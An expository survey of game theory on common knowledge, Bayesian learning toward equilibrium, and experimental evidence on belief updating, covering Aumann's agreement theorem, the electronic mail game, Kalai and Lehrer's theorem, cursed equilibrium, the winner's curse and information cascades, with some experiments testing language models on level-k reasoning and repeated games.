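Knowing each other's posteriors isn't enough to make two players agree. In an example of Aumann's, there are four equally likely states, and the event is that the state is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}. Bob learns only whether it is 4. If the true state is 1, Ann's posterior is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3, and each knows the other's. But Bob can't rule out state 3, in which Ann would not know his posterior. If Bob now announces 1/3, that rules out state 4 for both of them. Ann then announces 1/2, which rules out state 3, because in that state she would have announced 0. Bob's posterior becomes 1/2, the same as Ann's.

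People often still disagree after hearing each other out. Morris treats this as perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors, since they would make open disagreement impossible. But Aumann's agreement theorem needs more than a common prior. Aumann noted that people may suspect each other of systematic bias. If Ann thinks Bob overreacts to bad news, she can no longer treat his posterior as a reliable summary of his evidence.

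Lederman (2014), in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, identifies four assumptions that Aumann's proof uses but his theorem does not state. It must be common knowledge which prior the two people share, that both update by Bayes' rule, that anyone who knows something knows that they know it, and that they update only on truths. Lederman then constructs cases in which one of these facts is not common knowledge and the two people disagree, even though they share a prior and update correctly on true evidence.

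An open disagreement therefore doesn't show that priors differ. In most real disputes, the premise most likely to fail is common knowledge that everyone reasons well. It can fail if one person slightly doubts the other's judgement or suspects that the other doubts theirs.

Agents can agree even when they reason badly. *Agreement and Statistical Efficiency in Bayesian Perception Models* (Deshpande, Mossel and Sohn, 2023) represents language models as Bayesian agents that each see one toss of a coin with an unknown bias, then keep sending each other simulated tosses drawn from their current beliefs. If each agent understands how the other produces these messages, they converge on the best estimate from their combined evidence. Agents that mistake the messages for new tosses of the real coin also come to agree, but they become certain of a value that depends on chance and is not the best estimate.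 This is a theorem about idealised agents, and the paper does not test it on actual language models.

### The electronic mail game

Common knowledge can also matter for coordination, and a long finite chain of "I know that you know" may not be a good substitute for it. *The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) showed this with the following example, slightly simplified here.

Two firms must each decide whether to switch to a new technical standard. The standard works with probability 0.49, the value used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the argument, *Rubinstein's Proof*. Only firm 1 learns whether the standard works. A firm that doesn't switch gets 0. A firm that switches gets 1 if the standard works and the other firm switches too, and loses 2 otherwise. If it were common knowledge that the standard worked, both firms switching would be an equilibrium.

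Instead, the firms rely on email. If the standard works, firm 1's computer automatically sends a message to notify firm 2's computer, which automatically sends back a confirmation. Firm 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 0.1 chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one is lost. On average, the computers send ten messages. Each firm sees only how many messages its own computer sent.

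If firm 1's computer sent nothing, the standard doesn't work and firm 1 stays put. If firm 2's computer sent nothing, either the standard doesn't work (prior probability 0.51) or it works and the first message got lost (prior probability 0.49 × 0.1 = 0.049). Firm 2 therefore thinks there is a 0.91 probability that the standard doesn't work, and it stays put too.

Now suppose firm 1's computer sent one message and got no answer. Firm 1 knows that the standard works. Its own message may have got lost, with probability 0.1, or the message arrived and the reply got lost, with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. So the probability that firm 1's own message got lost is

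0.1 / (0.1 + 0.09) = 1 / (2 − 0.1) ≈ 0.53

In that case firm 2 sent nothing and, as we have just seen, does not switch. Even if firm 2 would switch in the other case, firm 1's expected payoff from switching is at most 0.47 × 1 − 0.53 × 2, or about −0.58, so firm 1 does not switch either.

Firm 2 is in the same position if its computer sent one message and got no answer. With probability 0.53 its confirmation was lost, in which case firm 1 sent exactly one message and does not switch. Firm 2 therefore does not switch either. The same reasoning then applies to firm 1 after two messages, to firm 2 after two, and so on. Neither firm ever switches, even after a hundred messages, when both have long known that the standard works.

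A more reliable network doesn't help, because even if only one message in a thousand gets lost, a firm whose last message went unanswered still thinks it slightly more likely than not that the message never arrived. Sending fewer messages would help. If firm 1's computer sent a single message, without any confirmations, firm 1 could switch whenever the standard worked and firm 2 could switch whenever it received the message. Firm 1 would expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 = 0.7 from switching, so this is an equilibrium, and the firms coordinate on a working standard 90% of the time. Confirmations destroy this equilibrium because they give each firm a new reason to wonder what the other has heard.

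The example also shows that two belief hierarchies can agree for a hundred levels and still require different actions, so a model that closely approximates players' beliefs may not predict their play. According to *Faulty Communication*, coordination still fails when messages are timed more realistically and in some arrangements with more than two players.

The dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge* argues that common knowledge matters little in explaining how people behave. Rubinstein's conclusion that firms would refuse to switch even after a hundred messages does depend on a long chain of reasoning, which real firms may not follow. Suppose firm 2 switches once it has heard from firm 1. Firm 1's best response is to switch once its computer has sent two messages. Firm 2's best response is then to wait until its own computer has sent two, firm 1's is to wait for three, and so on. Each round of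 reasoning raises a firm's threshold by one message, so firms that reason only a few steps ahead would usually coordinate.

### How many steps language models take

Few experiments have tested language models on higher-order beliefs in games with payoffs, and most of those count steps of reasoning. A level-0 player follows some simple rule, a level-1 player best-responds to level 0, a level-2 player best-responds to level 1, and so on. In one well-known game, the player who guesses closest to two-thirds of the average guess wins. If level-0 players guess 50 on average, level-1 players guess 33 and level-2 players guess 22. In equilibrium, everyone guesses 0. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (2025) notes that people most often guess at level 1 or 2. But a language model may have read hundreds of discussions of this game, so a low guess is weak evidence that it reasoned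 about other players' beliefs.

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) therefore introduces a new game and alters three familiar ones. In the new game, five players sit in a ring and each chooses a number up to 20. They earn that number, plus 10 if it is exactly 3 below their left neighbour's or plus 3 if it is exactly 7 above their right neighbour's. Successive levels of reasoning choose 20, 17, 14, 11, 18, 15, 12, 19, 16 and 13. Each of these levels has its own number, and a model that only subtracts 3 each time goes wrong after 11, when it chooses 8 instead of 18.

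One study tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek v4 Pro and two smaller open models at reasoning depths of up to ten steps. When the prompt described how deeply the opponents reasoned, the models generally reasoned to the right depth. When they made mistakes, they took the wrong number of steps but worked out each best response correctly. Accuracy fell sharply when the models had to infer an opponent's depth from 30 of its past moves, even where those moves were regular enough to reveal it reliably.

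Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026), in *Beyond Successful Play*, found a similar gap in hide-and-seek, a repeated game in which one player tries to match the other's choice and the other tries to avoid a match. The opponents were algorithms with explicit beliefs about what the model would do next, so the researchers could check the model's second-order beliefs against the truth. Given the opponent's updating rules, GPT-5.4 predicted the probability of its next move almost exactly in 52 of 54 cases. Without the rules, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had an average squared error of 0.027, about twice the 0.013 it would have got by always answering 50%. But it could use a correct belief when the researchers supplied one, picking the best action in 52 of 54 decisions, up from 36.

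In both experiments, the models were much better at reasoning from another player's beliefs or depth than at inferring them from play. The experiments used models weaker than the best available at the end of 2026, so the gap may have narrowed since.

Thinking about others' beliefs can also make play worse. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) tested four models in auctions where the best bid is one's true value, whatever the others do or think. The models bid 2.67 below value on average. When prompted to consider what the other bidders expected of them, they bid 3.47 below, though one model, Gemini, bid closer to its value.

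Every player knew the payoffs in the two tests of depth and belief tracking, so neither test reproduces the problem the two firms faced. Global games come closer, because players must coordinate while each has only a noisy private signal of the payoffs. *Recursive Reasoning or Statistical Extrapolation?* (2026) points to another advantage of these games, which is that the equilibrium depends only on current conditions, so a model whose choices follow the results of earlier rounds is extrapolating from them instead of reasoning about the other players.

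## Whether repeated Bayesian learning leads to equilibrium

Players who meet many times can learn about each other from experience instead of relying on reasoning alone. Suppose a counterpart chooses A or B every round, and you know that it plays A either 80% of the time or 50% of the time. The truth is 80%. Each A multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each B multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. The average change in the logarithm of the odds per round is

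0.8 × ln 1.6 + 0.2 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.19

If you start with odds of 9 to 1 against the truth, you reach even odds after about 11 rounds on average. If you start at one in a million, it takes about 72 rounds. If you give the truth a prior probability of zero, you never reach even odds, because Bayes' rule multiplies the prior and the result stays zero.

Learning can also go wrong when the counterpart's actual strategy is not among the hypotheses you consider. If the counterpart plays A 60% of the time, the log-odds of 80% against 50% fall by about 0.08 per round on average, and you become increasingly certain of 50%. If it repeats the cycle A, A, A, A, B, you become certain of 80% and keep giving B a 20% chance each round, even though the pattern makes B easy to predict.

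In a real game the counterpart is usually learning too, so its behaviour changes as it learns about you. Bayesian learning is still possible, but you have to learn the counterpart's whole strategy, which is a rule that gives its next move after every possible history. A player who updates and then responds is still following a fixed rule, even though its moves change.

### The theorem of Kalai and Lehrer

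*Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which players who learn by Bayesian updating end up in equilibrium. The players repeat a game forever and discount future payoffs. Each player knows its own payoffs, but not necessarily anyone else's, and starts with beliefs about the others' strategies.

The theorem assumes that each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, taking future rounds into account. It also assumes that any event with positive probability under the players' true strategies has positive probability under each player's beliefs. In a working-paper version, Kalai and Lehrer used a stronger condition that is easier to picture. They called it a *grain of truth*, and it requires each player to give positive probability to the exact strategy the opponent has chosen.

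If both premises hold, the players eventually predict future play accurately, and their play comes close to that of a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

Predictions improve because large errors cannot continue forever. If you give the true strategy a prior probability of w, the probability you assign to any sequence of moves is at least w times its true probability. Your expected prediction errors, measured on the same logarithmic scale as before and added up over all rounds, therefore cannot exceed ln(1/w). With w = 1/10, this limit is about 2.3. Predicting 50% when the truth is 80% adds 0.19 per round, so you could make that mistake for only about 12 rounds.

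Accurate predictions lead to equilibrium because a best response to a nearly correct forecast is nearly a best response to what the others actually do. However, the forecast only has to be correct for histories that occur. A firm might keep its price high because it expects a price cut to start a price war. It never cuts its price, so it never finds out whether the rival would have retaliated. This belief can be wrong under the theorem, which guarantees only that the firms' behaviour looks like an equilibrium, in this case one in which the rival would retaliate.

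Players also need not learn each other's payoffs. An investor may come to predict perfectly that a partner will keep its promises without ever finding out whether the partner is reliable or an opportunist with good reasons to keep them. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach or limit how long they take to reach it, since a small enough w can delay learning for any length of time.

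### Where a grain of truth could come from

The theorem assumes that players have suitable beliefs. A repeated game has uncountably many strategies, and a prior can give positive probability to only countably many of them. A player therefore can't guarantee suitable beliefs by giving some probability to every strategy the opponent could use.

Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, showed why it is hard for players to both learn to predict each other and respond optimally to their predictions. In matching pennies, for example, each player chooses heads or tails, and the first player wants the choices to match while the second doesn't. Suppose both players consider the same broad set of deterministic strategies, and each can learn to predict any strategy in it. If both players' own strategies were in the set, the first would eventually predict every move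 and match it, while the second would eventually predict every move and avoid a match. They can't both succeed, so at least one player must be using a strategy outside the set. More generally, Nachbar showed that the best response to a broad set of strategies tends to fall outside that set.

This doesn't contradict Kalai and Lehrer's result, because players whose initial beliefs are close to an equilibrium can satisfy both premises. But then much of the coordination that learning was meant to explain has happened before the game begins.

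Harsanyi's types can give players a grain of truth, though again only because the players begin in an equilibrium. If each player has finitely many possible types and everyone follows a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, each player knows which strategy the others would use for each type. The true type has positive prior probability, so the true strategy does too, as the grain-of-truth condition requires.

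Foster and Young (2001), in *Impossibility of predicting*, showed that private payoffs can also make learning impossible. Suppose that in matching pennies, again, a small random amount from a continuous range is added to each payoff before the first round, and each player sees only its own payoffs. Every exact set of payoffs now has probability zero, so players' beliefs no longer automatically contain a grain of truth. A rational player also strictly prefers heads or tails unless its forecast equals one exact number, so it almost never randomises. But in this kind of game, both players can forecast accurately only if each randomises in proportions that leave the other indifferent. Foster and Young conclude that in some very simple games of this type, players almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately, and almost never come close to a Nash equilibrium.

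One response is to relax the standard of rationality. In *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium*, players hold one hypothesis at a time about their opponents' strategies, test it often against recent moves, and adopt a new one when it fails. Their strategies are only approximately best replies to their beliefs. These players can come to adopt a true hypothesis they had ruled out, which a strict Bayesian can't do.

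Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, kept Bayes' rule and looked for a set of strategies that contains its own best responses. The set of all computer programs doesn't work, because a program generally can't compute the best response to a broad prior over programs. They therefore gave the programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions such as "Will this program output 1 with probability greater than 0.5?" The program being asked about may also use the oracle. This could create a paradox, since a program could query the oracle about its own output and then output the opposite. The oracle avoids this by answering at random in borderline cases, much as a player in matching pennies tosses the coin to avoid being predicted.

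The set of programs with access to the oracle includes every ordinary program and also the Bayesian best responses to priors over the set. This solves Nachbar's problem, but no computer can fully implement the oracle, although an algorithm can approximate it in the limit. Leike and colleagues also found that a grain of truth isn't enough for convergence when players don't know their environment, because a Bayesian may stop exploring too early. Their convergence result is for players who use *Thompson sampling*, which means drawing one hypothesis at random from the posterior and acting for a while as if it were true.

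### Learning what each type does

In the games discussed so far, each player keeps the same payoffs throughout. In many other games, players meet a new counterpart with a newly drawn type each round, and have to learn both how common each type is and what each type does.

*Learning to Play Bayesian Games* (Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine, 2004) showed that the outcome depends on what players observe after each round. Suppose an investor knows that a quarter of partners are reliable and sees that 35% of all partners offer guarantees. That rate is consistent with the habits assumed at the start, with reliable partners offering guarantees 80% of the time and opportunists 20%, but it is equally consistent with both types offering them 35% of the time. After a guarantee, the posterior probability that the partner is reliable is 0.57 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, so the investor should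 invest in the first case and stay out in the second. More data on how often partners offer guarantees can't distinguish the two cases. The investor has to find out which partners were reliable, which may never happen if the investor stays out.

Dekel and colleagues concluded more generally that if players observe enough to learn what each type does, they will usually also learn how common each type is, and their priors will come to agree. Players who observe too little for that may hold on to wrong beliefs about each other's strategies, and their play need not be a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium in which players permanently disagree about the frequencies of types is therefore difficult to justify as the result of learning.

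In signalling games, players also never learn how a receiver would react to a signal that nobody sends. *Learning and Type Compatibility in Signaling Games* gives an example in which a sender, equally likely to be a high or a low type, chooses In or Out. Either type gets 0 from Out. From In, the high type gets 2 if the receiver accepts and −2 if not, and the low type gets 1 if the receiver accepts and −3 if not. The receiver wants to accept if the probability of a high type is above 1/3. In one equilibrium both types choose Out because the receiver would reject anyone who chose In.

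Fudenberg and He let the players learn by repeating this game, with senders who at first think rejection slightly more likely than acceptance. Senders who care only about the current round always choose Out, so they learn nothing. A patient sender tries In, because finding out that the receiver accepts would benefit it in every later round. The high type has more to gain and less to lose, so it keeps trying for at least as long as the low type. The receiver eventually notices and starts to accept. With the starting beliefs in one of their numerical examples, this happens if the players value a payoff next round at least 92% as much as the same payoff now.

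In their general model, patience similarly guarantees that a signal won't make the receiver more suspicious of the type with more reason to send it. Like divinity, this result is too weak to remove the equilibrium without the guarantees from the investor's game.

### Players who know that others are learning from them

Fudenberg and He assume that senders don't try to influence what receivers will believe later. They justify this by positing a large population of strangers who meet at random, so one sender's behaviour has no noticeable effect on future receivers. When the same player is watched over many rounds, however, it has a reason to imitate another type.

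Suppose that each year a fund manager publicly either honours its commitments or breaks them. Each year a new investor decides whether to join before seeing what the manager does. The investor's payoffs are the same as before, so the investor joins only if the probability that the manager will honour its commitments is above 1/3. Only 4% of managers are of a type that always honours its commitments. The rest do whatever is most profitable.

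Suppose a manager honours its commitments every year. An investor who stays out must think the probability of honouring is at most 1/3. The committed type honours with certainty, so when the manager then honours, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of that type by at least 3. That probability rises from 4% to at least 12% after one refusal, and to at least 36% after two. From then on every investor joins, whatever they think about the other managers. An opportunist can therefore win investors' trust by honouring every year, and will go at most two years without new money.

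Fudenberg and Levine (1989) used this argument in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*. It places a limit on how long the others can doubt a player who persistently imitates a committed type, and the limit holds in every equilibrium. But the others must be able to see the player's conduct. If whether the manager kept its word were visible only to those who invested, the first refusal could leave the belief at 4% forever.

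Concern for reputation makes it hard to infer types from behaviour. If every opportunist honours its commitments, honouring them is no evidence of type, and the probability of the committed type stays at 4% even though investors correctly predict what the manager will do next year. In the experiments reported in *Convergence* (2012), some participants similarly became "teachers", choosing actions that would change their opponent's beliefs and lead to an outcome they preferred.

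### A theorem for language-model agents

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) extends Kalai and Lehrer's theorem to language-model agents. Language models usually choose their output partly at random, and experiments have found gaps between their beliefs and their actions. Kang therefore drops the theorem's assumption that agents play exact best responses to their beliefs. Instead, the agents use *posterior sampling*, as in the work on reflective oracles. Each agent draws one possible strategy for the opponent from its posterior and plays a best response to that strategy.

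The cost of sampling shrinks as the agent learns. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the agent gives the possible strategies probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, sampling loses at most

1 − (p₁² + p₂² + …)

compared with a best response to the whole posterior. With two possible strategies at 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is at most 0.02. Uncertainty between strategies that would call for the same response costs nothing, so the agent doesn't have to tell those apart.

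According to the theorem, if all agents learn to predict the course of play and eventually choose near-best responses to their beliefs, their play will come arbitrarily close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game. Agents that use posterior sampling meet the second condition if each has a finite list of possible opponent strategies that includes the true one, and play eventually rules out every strategy that would call for a different response. Kang also proves a weaker result, that agents who predict only the next move and respond to it converge to an equilibrium of the single round, such as mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma.

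Kang avoids Nachbar's impossibility result by following Norman (2022), who required players to learn and respond well only along the path that play takes. Kang excludes a class of games where this doesn't work, which includes matching pennies. In these games, any player who commits to a single action, to which the opponent then responds, gets less than the lowest payoff the opponent could hold them to by randomising. The theorem therefore doesn't cover hide-and-seek, in which GPT-5.4 had trouble inferring its opponents' beliefs.

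Kang tested the theory with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model much weaker than the best models at the end of 2026. Two copies played each other in five games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a game in which a seller can cheat a buyer on quality. Each game lasted at least 200 rounds and then continued with probability 0.75 after each round. The model chose an action with its reasoning switched off in one condition, first predicted the opponent's next move in another, and used posterior sampling in the third. Kang ran each combination of game and condition 20 times and scored rounds 190 to 200.

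By then nearly all play was consistent with some equilibrium of either the single round or the repeated game. The only exception was in the buyer-seller game, where the model without reasoning scored 0%. Kang then told the agents to "strongly expect" the opponent to follow a particular cooperative strategy and measured how often they followed the cooperative path. In every game, posterior sampling scored at least 99.5% and the other two methods scored 0%. When the agents had to learn their own payoffs from noisy observations, posterior sampling scored between 73% and 79%, and neither of the other methods exceeded 15%.

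These differences are large, but in the posterior-sampling condition the language model only read the history and named one strategy from a list. Ordinary code then simulated the candidate replies and chose the one with the highest payoff. In the experiment with unknown payoffs, code also computed the posterior over payoffs exactly. The other two methods had no such planner. In the prisoner's dilemma, the second method prompted the model to choose the action that would give it a better result given its prediction for that round. Against a cooperator, that action is to defect, which earns 5 points instead of 3. The experiments therefore show that a language model combined with a planning program can sustain cooperation when the prompt recommends it, but not that the model finds best responses by itself.

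They also don't test whether the model updates by Bayes' rule. Kang assumes that it does, based on other research that treats learning from a prompt as a form of Bayesian inference. All the scores are for actions, and Kang doesn't compare the strategies that the model named with a reference posterior. The prompt even said that the opponent's strategy might have changed and that recent rounds should count for more. A Bayesian learning one fixed strategy would not discount old evidence this way.

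Kang proves that the remaining condition, that play rules out the wrong strategies, holds for specially chosen lists of eight simple strategies. In the prisoner's dilemma, one strategy is to cooperate until the opponent defects and then defect forever. The other seven are fixed patterns that each include a defection within the first four rounds, so cooperation quickly rules them out. Kang left "always cooperate" off the list because it looks the same as the first strategy while both players cooperate. The experiments used a more forgiving version of the cooperative strategy, and Kang notes that the lists in the experiments may have been broader than those in the proof.

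The proof for these lists also assumes that the opponent follows the cooperative strategy from the start. In the experiments, the opponent was another copy of the model, which drew a new hypothesis and planned again every round. Its strategy was this whole procedure, which need not match any of the simple rules on the list. Nachbar's question therefore remains open for these agents: whether learners can include each other's strategies among the possibilities they consider.

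## How people update in games with private information

The learning theorems assume that players update by Bayes' rule and choose well given their beliefs. Economists have tested both assumptions on people since the 1980s, and researchers often compare language models' behavior with the results. People tend to infer too little from other players' moves, and their choices often don't fit the beliefs they state. How large these failures look depends partly on how experimenters measure beliefs.

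### Paying for honest probabilities

Suppose an experimenter asks the investor for the probability that the partner is reliable, and pays one dollar times the probability the investor gave to the true answer. This payment rewards exaggeration. An investor who believes the probability is 0.57 expects 0.57 × 0.57 + 0.43 × 0.43 = 0.51 dollars from reporting it honestly, and 0.57 dollars from claiming to be certain that the partner is reliable.

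Under a *proper scoring rule*, people get the highest expected score by reporting what they believe. The most common one is quadratic. If the investor reports a probability r that the partner is reliable, the score is 1 − (1 − r)² if the partner is reliable and 1 − r² if not. For an investor who believes the probability is p, reporting r lowers the expected score by exactly (r − p)², so the best report is p. Small errors lower the expected score very little, so the rule gives people little reason to be precise. An investor who believes 0.57 but reports 0.67 loses 0.01 in expected score, or 7 cents if a perfect score pays €7.

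People who dislike risk may still move their reports towards 0.5, because this makes the two possible payments more equal. Wolff and Folli (2024), in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, avoid this problem by making the score the probability of winning a fixed prize, since people prefer a higher chance of the prize whatever their attitude to risk. They also pay for the game in one randomly chosen round and for the stated belief in another, so participants can't use their reports to insure themselves against a bad result in the game.

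Paying people for accurate predictions can also change how they play. In a repeated game of matching pennies with unequal payoffs, Rutstrom and Wilcox, in *Stated beliefs versus inferred beliefs*, found that rewarding predictions with a scoring rule changed play in the early rounds, but only for players whose own payoffs were very uneven. Asking for predictions without paying for them had no such effect.

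### The winner's curse

In the auctions where four language models bid too low, each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. In a different auction, two bidders compete for a prize whose value neither knows. Each privately sees a signal, a random number between 1 and 4 with all values equally likely, and the prize is worth the sum of the two signals to the winner. The auction is *second-price*, meaning that the higher bidder wins and pays the other's bid.

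The other signal is 2.5 on average, so a bidder with signal x might bid x + 2.5. If both bidders do this and your signal is 1.5, you bid 4 and win only if the other signal, y, is below 1.5. You then pay y + 2.5 for a prize worth y + 1.5, so you lose 1 whatever y is.

You estimated the prize's average value correctly but didn't account for what you would learn from winning. If you win, the other signal averages 1.25, not 2.5. Economists call the resulting overbidding the *winner's curse*.

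In the symmetric equilibrium, each bidder bids twice their signal. If the other bidder has signal y and bids 2y, a bidder with signal x who wins earns x + y − 2y = x − y, which is positive only when x > y. A bid of 2x wins exactly when x > y, so no other bid does better. When both bidders are naive, one with a signal above 2.5 still makes money by winning, but winners earn only 0.5 on average, compared with 1 in equilibrium.

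Avery and Kagel published an experiment with this auction in 1997. *Cursed Rationalizability* (Cohen and Li, 2026) reports that inexperienced participants' bids followed the line 1.13x + 2.64, which was statistically indistinguishable from the naive x + 2.5 but clearly different from the equilibrium 2x. Experienced participants moved a little towards equilibrium, to 1.34x + 1.99, which still gives a bid of 4 for a signal of 1.5.

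More bidders make the problem worse, because the highest of many estimates tends to be further above the truth. Kagel and Levin (1986, *The Winner's Curse and Public Information in Common Value Auctions*) studied this in auctions where the winner paid their own bid. The prize had the same value for everyone, and each bidder saw an estimate that could fall anywhere within a known distance of that value. On average, the highest of four estimates is too high by 60% of that distance, and the highest of seven by 75%, so bidders should be more cautious in larger groups.

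Kagel and Levin's participants had all taken part in at least one earlier auction experiment. In groups of three or four, winners earned $4.32 per auction, while equilibrium predicted $7.48. In groups of six or seven, winners lost $0.54 per auction, while equilibrium predicted a profit of $4.82. Participants in the larger groups bid more aggressively in response to the extra competition. Kagel and Levin also announced the lowest estimate to everyone in some auctions, which in equilibrium should raise the seller's revenue. In the larger groups, the announcement lowered revenue by $1.79 per auction, probably because it corrected the winners' optimism.

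Beginners do even worse. *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* (Kagel and Levin, 2001) surveys data in which they lost an average of $2.57 per auction over their first nine auctions, and 40% went bankrupt. Construction managers, who bid for contracts professionally, also suffered from the winner's curse in the laboratory.

Hansen and Lott objected in 1991 that overbidding could be rational in these experiments, because participants could not lose more than the cash they started with. Kagel and Levin replied that nearly everyone had enough cash to make overbidding unprofitable. Limited losses should also encourage overbidding most in small groups, but participants overbid more in large ones. Lind and Plott got largely the same results when participants had a steady income from other auctions and agreed to work off any remaining debt by photocopying and running errands.

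Another explanation is that people enjoy winning. Holt and Sherman tested this with a game in which a buyer bids for a company that is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer as to its owner. Only the owner knows the company's value, and sells if the bid at least matches its value to the owner. If that value lies between 1.50 and 6.00, a buyer who ignores what acceptance reveals bids 3.56 when the best bid is 3.00. If it lies between 0.50 and 1.00, the same mistake leads to a bid of 0.81 when the best bid is 1.00, because the buyer overlooks that a higher bid would also win more valuable companies. Actual bids were even higher than 3.56 in the first case and even lower than 0.81 in the second, whereas a love of winning would have raised bids in both.

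### Cursed equilibrium

Eyster and Rabin (2005), in *Cursed Equilibrium*, turned this mistake into a general theory. Their players correctly predict how often others take each action but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A parameter χ between 0 and 1 measures the error. Each player chooses the action that maximises

(1 − χ) × (correct expected payoff) + χ × (expected payoff if others' actions were unrelated to their information)

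If every player does this and correctly predicts how often the others take each action, the result is a *cursed equilibrium*. This is an ordinary Bayesian Nash equilibrium when χ = 0, while players ignore the connection completely when χ = 1.

In the auction with two signals, a cursed bidder values the prize at x + (1 − χ)y + 2.5χ. The symmetric equilibrium bid is therefore

(2 − χ)x + 2.5χ

which equals 2x if χ is 0 and x + 2.5 if χ is 1. The slope of 1.34 for experienced bidders corresponds to a χ of 0.66. But whatever χ is, a bidder with a signal of 2.5 should bid 5, and the lines that Avery and Kagel estimated give about 5.5 for inexperienced bidders and 5.3 for experienced ones. Cursedness therefore doesn't account for all of the overbidding. Across many experimental datasets, however, Eyster and Rabin found that cursed values of χ fit better than the value of 0 that corresponds to full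 rationality.

The theory also applies to the investor. If partners follow their original fixed habits, a fully cursed investor acts as if both types offered guarantees equally often, and so keeps the prior of 1/4 after seeing a guarantee. With χ = 0.5, the posterior is 0.41, halfway between the prior and the correct 0.57. The investor wrongly stays out if χ is above 0.74.

People may learn more from events they have observed than from events they have to imagine. *Sequential Cursed Equilibrium* (Cohen and Li, 2022) models this difference and illustrates it with a trade that happens only if both players accept. In three equally likely states, player 1's payoff from trading is 3, 1 or −3, and player 2's is the opposite. Player 1 knows only whether the state is the third, and player 2 knows only whether it is the first. Player 1 therefore accepts in the first two states.

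Suppose player 2 knows that the state is either the second or the third. Player 1 will accept the trade only in the second state, where player 2 would lose 1 by trading, so player 2 should decline. A fully cursed player 2 thinks player 1 is equally likely to accept in either state and expects to gain 0.5, so they accept and lose 1 if the trade happens.

If player 2 instead sees player 1 accept before deciding, the original theory still predicts a trade. In a *sequential cursed equilibrium*, players neglect what hypothetical moves would reveal but learn from moves they observe, so player 2 now works out the state and declines. An investor who reasoned this way and saw a guarantee would update all the way to 0.57. Bidders in auctions make smaller errors when they can watch rivals drop out than when everyone submits a sealed bid, which gives some support to the distinction.

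The original theory also assumes that players know how often others take each action. This suggests a good deal of experience, but experienced players should also have noticed their losses. *Cursed Rationalizability*, published in September 2026, drops this assumption, so players can be wrong about how others will play. Its method starts with all possible actions and repeatedly removes any that a cursed player would not choose under any belief about the remaining actions.

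In the auction with two signals, this is enough to predict the naive bid. A fully cursed bidder thinks the prize is worth x + 2.5 whatever the other bidder does. In a second-price auction, bidding what one thinks the prize is worth is never worse than another bid and sometimes better, so one round of elimination leaves only x + 2.5, provided bidders don't rule out any rival bid at the start. The same procedure for rational bidders leaves every bid between x + 1 and x + 4. Cohen and Li acknowledge that the experiments they examine can't distinguish the new theory from cursed equilibrium.

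Neither theory fully explains the mistake. Charness and Levin replaced the owner of the company with a card that the buyer turned over, and people still bid too much. They mostly stopped overbidding when a simplified version presented the options as a choice between lotteries. People apparently find it hard to reason about events that haven't happened yet, even when there is no other player to think about.

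### Information cascades

When people make the same decision one after another, each can learn from the earlier choices. Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, had participants take turns guessing which of two equally likely urns the experimenters were using. Each participant saw one private draw, which pointed to the correct urn two times out of three, and heard the earlier guesses but not the earlier draws. Correct guesses earned money.

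Suppose the first two people guess A, each following their own draw. Their guesses make the odds 4 to 1 in favour of A. If the third person draws a B, the odds fall only to 2 to 1, so they should still guess A. That guess reveals nothing about the third draw, so the fourth person and everyone after them are in the same position. This is an *information cascade*. A hundred people may make the same guess on the evidence of only two draws, and if everyone reasons this way, one cascade in five settles on the wrong urn.

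Cascades formed in most of the periods where the early guesses lined up like this, which suggests that people can infer hidden information from moves. But in sequences of six people, participants guessed against the cascade more than 25% of the time when their own draw contradicted it, and nearly 5% of the time when their draw agreed with it. *Informational cascades in the laboratory* (Huck and Oechssler, 1999) reports a separate experiment in which the rule "follow your own signal" explained the data much better than Bayesian updating.

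Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2004), in *Self-correcting Information Cascades*, offered an explanation based on noise. They ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 people, with draws that were correct either 5/9 or 6/9 of the time. In theory, a cascade should have formed and lasted in every sequence. Cascades formed in all 322, but at least one broke in 297 of them. In 84% of breaks, the person who broke the cascade had a draw that contradicted it.

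In their model, people make mistakes, but less often when a mistake would lower their expected payoff more, and everyone allows for this. In Anderson and Holt's game, going against a cascade of two A guesses lowers the chance of being right by 1/3 for someone who drew a B, and by 7/9 for someone who drew an A. If we ignore the effect of earlier mistakes on beliefs, an error rate of 25% in the first case implies a rate of about 7% in the second, not far from the 5% observed. Going against the cascade is therefore evidence that a player drew a B, so later players learn from it, and in the long run beliefs settle on the correct urn.

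The model fitted better when it allowed for both noise and a tendency to give too little weight to what earlier guesses had revealed. Cursed players err in the same direction, although the players in this experiment had observed the guesses and did not have to imagine them.

### Acting against one's own beliefs

In *Stated Beliefs and Play in Normal-Form Games*, Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker (2008) tested whether people choose best responses to the beliefs they state. Participants played 14 two-player games with three actions for each player, and reported how likely they thought their opponent was to take each action. They could see both players' payoffs, so these beliefs were about the opponent's move, not a hidden type. On average, participants failed to best-respond to their stated beliefs in almost half of the games.

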